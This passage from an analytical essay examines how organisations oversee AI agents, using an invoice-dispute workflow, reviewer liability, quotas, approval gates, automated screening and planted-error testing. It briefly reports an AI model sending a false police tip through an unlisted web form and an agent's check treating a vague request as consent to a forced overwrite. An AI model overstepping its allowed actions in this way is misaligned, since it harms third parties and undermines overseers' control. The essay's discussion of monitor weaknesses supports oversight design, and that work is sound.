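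At the invoice company, most of the responsibility belongs to the deploying organisation, which chose the threshold and knows how many managers it employs. Mitchell and colleagues argue that in practice users now carry almost the whole burden of overseeing agents. They propose that developers build in pauses and screens that help people regain their understanding of the task, and that organisations rotate reviewers, maintain their skills and train them to recognise fatigue.

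A supplier shouldn't have to work out which of these parties made the mistake. The company that sent the demand should answer to the supplier and then recover its costs from the developer if the software was defective.

### Should the reviewer be liable?

The best argument for holding reviewers liable is that they are often the last people who can prevent a particular harm. The developer has never seen this invoice, and the executive who bought the software doesn't know that the supplier objected yesterday. If the manager read that objection and approved the demand anyway, it would be strange to blame only the company. Personal liability can also make it harder for an employer to overrule a reviewer. Engineers and doctors can refuse to sign off on unsafe work partly because their own licences are at stake.

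However, liability can't give the manager more time or a record of a phone call. In the experiment where researchers tried to make pilots feel accountable, they found no significant improvement. Liability may also leave the company with too little responsibility. If managers are liable for wrong demands, the company has less reason to fix the trigger or hire a second manager.

Liability could also make managers too cautious. In the earlier model of a manager's doubts, 8 of 400 demands are wrong, sending a wrong demand costs 90, and rejecting a sound one costs 10.

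| What the manager does | Wrong demands sent | Sound demands rejected | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 8 | 0 | 720 |
| Tries to make the fewest mistakes | 6.6 | 0.6 | 600 |
| Weighs the two losses as the company does | 3.5 | 13 | 445 |
| Fears sending a wrong demand 49 times as much as rejecting a sound one | 1.3 | 62 | 737 |

Mild pressure on a manager who approves nearly everything could reduce the daily loss from 600 to 445. But a manager frightened enough to reject 62 sound demands a day costs the company slightly more than one who approves everything unread. This is a real danger, because a supplier may sue over a wrong demand, but no one sues over a sound demand that was never sent.

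The case against liability is much stronger for ordinary mistakes, especially when the company sets the pace, than for a manager who falsifies a record or ignores a contradiction they have seen. Sterz's conditions suggest that a reviewer can fairly be held responsible if they had the power, the knowledge and a reasonable chance to pay attention but did not use them. The company would have to prove that the reviewer had all three, since it holds the records of how many cases it sent and how quickly it expected an answer.

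Reviewers also need protection when they say no. The Platform Work Directive protects a delivery platform's overseers, but the four laws give the invoice manager no equivalent protection. If the company also made the manager personally liable, the manager could be reprimanded for holding up 400 demands and sued for letting one through.

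## Designs for stepping in, and how well they are tested

A liability rule can't give a manager time to read 400 demands a day, so the company has to change what reaches the manager and what people can still do after a demand has gone out. It can step in at several points, starting before the software opens a case.

### Limits on what software may start

The invoice company could let the software open a case only if the overcharge is above a certain sum and somebody has confirmed the contract file within the past year. Reviewers would spend no time on the cases this rule blocks. But the rule would also block some sound cases, and the company would never learn about those unless clerks kept checking some invoices without cases.

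Limits are harder to write for an agent that works out its own tasks. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose a "behavioral envelope", a written specification of the agents, tools and data an application may use, the points where it must pause for a person, and how far it may rearrange itself while running. Separate software enforces the specification, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agent. Their prototype demonstrates some of the core mechanisms, which is evidence that software can enforce such limits, but not that people can write good ones. Anthropic gave the model that sent the false police tip a specific list of forbidden actions, but the list left out web forms.

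### Quotas and the arXiv cap

A quota limits how many tasks can start, regardless of what they are. arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before journal review, tightened its quota on October 1, 2026 to protect its volunteer moderators. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the latest batch generated almost 9,000 support tickets (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Each submitter may now make up to two submissions a month and have up to three active at once, and rejected submissions count toward the limit (Avasthi, 2026).

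People start these submissions, often with help from AI, so this isn't machine-started work. But the moderators have the same problem as the invoice manager, because software has made work much easier to produce than to check.

Submissions still rose, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4 percent more than in September. Submissions had grown by an average of about 2.8 percent a month over the previous two years, so the first month gives no sign that the cap slowed their growth. But one month is little evidence, and the rise might have been larger without the cap.

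The cap applies to whoever submits a paper, not to every author. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit. The cap also does not limit the total, so if 30,000 people each submitted two papers, moderators would receive 60,000 without anyone breaking the rule.

Avasthi also objects to the principle of the cap, because it makes the amount of science entering the record depend on moderators' time instead of on how much science people are doing. The cap does have this drawback, but moderators' time was limited before it too, and without a cap the surplus submissions wait in a queue or get less attention. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

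The invoice company could use a quota more effectively, because all its cases come from one program and it can cap the total. It should rank the cases first, so that the quota removes the least valuable ones, and keep a list of the cases left out.

### Approving plans

Once a task exists, a person can approve the plan for it without approving each step, so one decision covers a lot of work. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans, which suggests that people take this decision seriously, though they may not be rejecting the right plans.

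It can also be hard to tell what an approval covers. When Anthropic reviewed dangerous actions that its automated check had let through, it found that in most cases the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the check treated this as consent to a forced overwrite of shared code. A manager's approval of "pursue these suppliers" is similarly ambiguous. A plan should therefore name every irreversible action it includes, and software should check the agent's actions against what the plan allows.

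### Gates for irreversible actions

An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. According to the principle on human oversight, people can't approve every action in a long task, so they should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. At other points, they can monitor the agent, review its work in batches or use AI to help them. They can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

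Requiring approval only for irreversible actions fits the evidence on approval fatigue better than requiring it for every command. Only 0.8 percent of the actions in Anthropic's API records appeared irreversible, so this rule would stop an agent about once in 125 actions. People may read these rarer prompts more carefully, but the principle comes from a review of company practice and government guidance, not from an experiment comparing the two approaches.

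The principle also requires a measure of reliability that tired reviewers can't distort. If the company measures reliability by counting approvals, a manager who approves requests without reading them will make the software look perfect, and the company will relax the approval requirement when it is most needed.

Anthropic restricts some actions more tightly than a gate would. Its automated check is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. The user has to leave the automated mode or run the command personally. This prevents reflexive approval but is somewhat annoying when the transfer is legitimate.

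### Veto windows

A veto window keeps work moving when the reviewer is busy, but it also lets unreviewed mistakes through. Suppose a manager looks at 60 percent of demands before the window closes and catches 25 percent of the wrong ones among them. The window then stops 15 percent of wrong demands. A gate, where every demand waits for the same manager's approval, would stop 25 percent, but suppliers' demands would pile up.

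The length of a veto window matters less than who is there to use it. A 24-hour window that opens at six on a Friday evening closes before anyone is back at work. Robodebt and the 737 MAX show that a chance to object does little for people who lack the knowledge or time to use it. A veto window makes most sense when the person notified has information the software lacks and someone can correct a mistake afterwards. At the invoice company, the buyer who negotiated the price would be a better person to notify than the manager.

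### Automated screening

A company can also have a second machine screen an agent's actions before a person reviews them. Claude Code's automated check blocks some of the actions the agent proposes, after which the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. If the agent is running without a user interface, the run ends instead. This fallback handles repeated blocks, but it can't stop a dangerous action that the check allows.

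Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions, and it blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless actions. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

Screening can leave a human reviewer with fewer actions to check and make the dangerous ones easier to spot. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, a check with these error rates would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. About one in six of the blocked actions would then be dangerous, and people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common. However, a reviewer who saw only the blocked actions would not see the other two or so dangerous ones.

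One objection is that this merely moves trust from one machine to another. In March the check ran on a Claude model, so the agent and its supervisor came from the same company and might share blind spots. If both misread the same vague instruction, the check adds no protection.

The reply is that a company can test the second machine far more thoroughly than it can test a person. The check doesn't tire over thousands of cases, and it blocked most of the commands that the 1,053 testers let through. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from it so that they can't persuade it to approve a command. Apollo Research, an outside AI safety startup, tried synthetic attacks on the check for two weeks, and Anthropic then strengthened it. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell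 from 12 to 7 percent.

This is a good reply to the claim that nothing has improved, but users still rely mostly on tests that the agent's maker ran or commissioned. Anthropic also concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every command carefully, though few people seem to.

### Samples, batches and planted errors

Somebody also has to examine the cases that an automated check lets through. If a reviewer reads 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no errors, the company can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. But that assumes the reviewer would have noticed every error. If the reviewer catches only 70 percent of errors, the company can be equally confident only that the rate is below 1.4 percent. Reading one case in ten can stop at most a tenth of the errors, so sampling is mainly useful for measuring reliability without depending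 on approval rates.

In batch review, the agent finishes a whole unit of work and the reviewer sees all the changes together, which reduces the number of decisions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it because it lets people evaluate related actions side by side. For example, forty cases against one supplier look suspicious together, although each looks unremarkable alone. But one careless click can approve all forty, so batch review suits reversible actions.

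The company can plant errors to measure how many a reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A precise estimate takes weeks. If the company plants 15 errors a week and the manager's true catch rate is 70 percent, one week's result could easily be off by 23 points in either direction. After ten weeks, the margin shrinks to about 7 points.

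Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because obvious ones would make reviewers look better than they are. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to rate people's performance. A manager who fears for their job might reject anything odd, which would raise the catch rate but also stop many sound demands. The company should therefore count both the errors caught and the sound demands rejected. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands shows that the method can measure reviewers, but it didn't test whether reviewers improve after months of planted errors.

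### Stopping, undoing and recording

A stop button is useful only if the agent can't get round it. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published in September 2026, tries to prevent this through the model's own behaviour, barring Microsoft's in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The draft is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It is a statement of intent, so it can't yet provide evidence of how the models behave.

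A model may fail to follow a rule about shutdown, so a company also needs a switch outside the model that the agent can't change. The switch also has to turn off the trigger, because if the manager stops today's demands but leaves the scan running, the software will open the same cases tomorrow. Stopping can also leave a task half finished, with the demand sent but the clerk's call cancelled.

Engineers at Google Cloud have proposed grouping an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them together. That could work for database changes. The invoice company can't unsend a letter, but it can apologise and return the money.

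Records let somebody correct the cause of an error. Each case's record should include the trigger and its setting at the time, the documents the software used, the person who approved the case and the accountable owner. If a supplier proves that one demand relied on last year's contract, the owner can use the records to find every other case that used the same file. In the design by Luo and Leon-Garcia, the software that enforces the limits also logs the agents' interactions. Storing these records takes few resources, but somebody still has to search them.

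### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Every design that keeps a person in the workflow depends on that person staying capable. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from Bainbridge's point that skills fade without use, and add that overseers begin to approve work because it reads well. If a developer then treats those approvals as a sign of success, training rewards agents for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if no one intends this, and the next approval becomes easier still.

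The earlier steps have some support. Testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether people lose skills for long. Some of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from people who used AI to write essays, which is quite different from overseeing an agent. The last step, from careless approvals to worse agents, is a plausible prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a potential loop.

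They propose remedies for developers and for the organisations that use agents:

- Deliberate friction makes the reviewer think before approving. For example, reviewers might record their own answer before they see the agent's, or explain what assumption their approval rests on.
- Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. Shifts and compulsory breaks limit how long anyone reviews.
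- Practice without automation keeps up the skills that people need to judge the agent's work.
- Separate roles ensure that the person who approves the work doesn't benefit from approving it.

Friction takes a lot of time when there are many cases. If the manager spent 30 seconds on each case typing the correct price before seeing the software's figure, 400 cases a day would take another 3.3 hours. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

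Their position paper collects remedies from earlier research, adds a few new ones and tests none of them. In Skitka's experiments, telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no difference, which gives some reason for caution. Requiring reviewers to enter an answer may work better than reminding them, although a tired manager can always copy the software's figure into the box. Breaks and rotation are more promising in one respect, because they don't rely on reviewers to notice that their attention has slipped.

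Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that people only have to judge the results of a search engine, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. Their reply is only partly convincing, because the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after they stopped using AI. But people can also adapt to approval prompts by no longer reading them.

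Mitchell and colleagues only partly accept the second view, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but reading an explanation takes the same attention that is running out, and a wrong explanation can increase trust. The experiments with Magentic-UI support them. A clearer record did not change how many errors people caught, and it made people more confident when they missed one.

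The third is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that this depends on future advances, and that training on people's preferences can't solve the problem if those people have stopped judging carefully. A more modest version is harder to dismiss, because automated checks already catch more planted commands than typical reviewers do, even without perfect alignment. Companies may therefore do best to keep people for decisions that need local knowledge or authority, and leave routine screening to machines they test regularly.

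### The invoice workflow, redesigned

The old workflow produces 400 cases a day, including 8 wrong demands, and the manager has six hours to read the cases. Suppose the manager catches a quarter of the wrong demands, more than the coding testers caught but well below half. The manager then stops two wrong demands a day and sends six. Every step of the redesign below relies on an assumption.

| Step | Assumption | Cases left | Wrong demands among them | People's time |
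|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The trigger skips the smallest sums | It skips 100 cases, 2 of them wrong | 300 | 6 | None |
| 2. The manager and a buyer approve the day's suppliers | They hold 20 cases, 1 of them wrong | 280 | 5 | 15 minutes each |
| 3. An automated check picks out doubtful cases | It picks 70, including 4 of the 5 wrong ones | 70 doubtful, 210 others | 4 and 1 | None |
| 4. A clerk phones about the doubtful cases before the manager decides | The clerk would have phoned anyway, and notes take 1 minute each | 70 | 4 | 70 minutes |
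| 5. The manager reads the doubtful cases, 20 random others and 3 planted errors | Each takes 3 minutes, and the manager catches 70% of errors | 93, including planted ones | 4.1, plus 3 planted | 279 minutes |
| 6. The other 190 demands go out after a veto window of one working day | Nobody uses the window | 190 | 0.9 | None |
| 7. A clerk checks invoices that have no case | 20 a day, at 2 minutes each | Not applicable | Not applicable | 40 minutes |

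In step 2, the buyer can mention a price agreed by phone before the software sends anything. In step 5, all the cases arrive in one queue, so the manager can't tell which are doubtful, random or planted. Almost 8 percent of the cases in the queue are wrong, compared with 2 percent before. The three minutes include time to type the correct price before seeing the software's figure. If a supplier later proves a demand wrong, the software stops opening cases based on the same contract file until the accountable owner checks that file.

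A catch rate of 70 percent is optimistic but has some basis. In the earlier bell-curve model, a manager who weighed the losses correctly would catch about 70 percent of the unjustified demands in such a queue, while rejecting 7 percent of the justified ones. When 95 percent of demands are justified, a review needs a catch rate of two thirds to be worthwhile, and 70 percent is just above that.

A wrong demand still costs 90. If the smallest overcharges are worth 1 each, the rest must average 13 to keep the overall average at 10. Cases held in step 2 cost nothing, and the losses don't include people's time.

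| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's reviewing time | 6 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Everyone's reviewing time | 6 hours | 7 hours |
| Wrong demands sent | 6 | 2.1 |
| Sound demands rejected | 1.5 | 6 |
| Small overcharges not pursued | 0 | 98 |
| Loss | 555 | 368 |

Over 250 working days, the number of wrong demands sent falls from 1,500 to about 530. People spend an extra hour a day on review, but clerks make about 100 fewer phone calls.

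The result depends heavily on steps 3 and 5. If the automated check picked cases no better than chance, the company would send 3.9 wrong demands a day. If the check worked but the manager still caught only a quarter of errors, it would send 4.0. If both failed, it would send 4.6, which is still fewer than 6 because the first two steps remove three wrong demands before the manager reads anything. But the daily loss would be about 516, so most of the benefit would be gone.

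The company might also get much of the improvement without a redesign. In the old workflow, a manager who weighed the losses perfectly would reduce the daily loss from 555 to 445, which is more than half of the total saving. Reviewing three planted errors a day would take the manager nine minutes at the new pace. The company should plant these errors for a month or two before changing anything else, because the redesign is worth much less if the manager already catches half of the errors.
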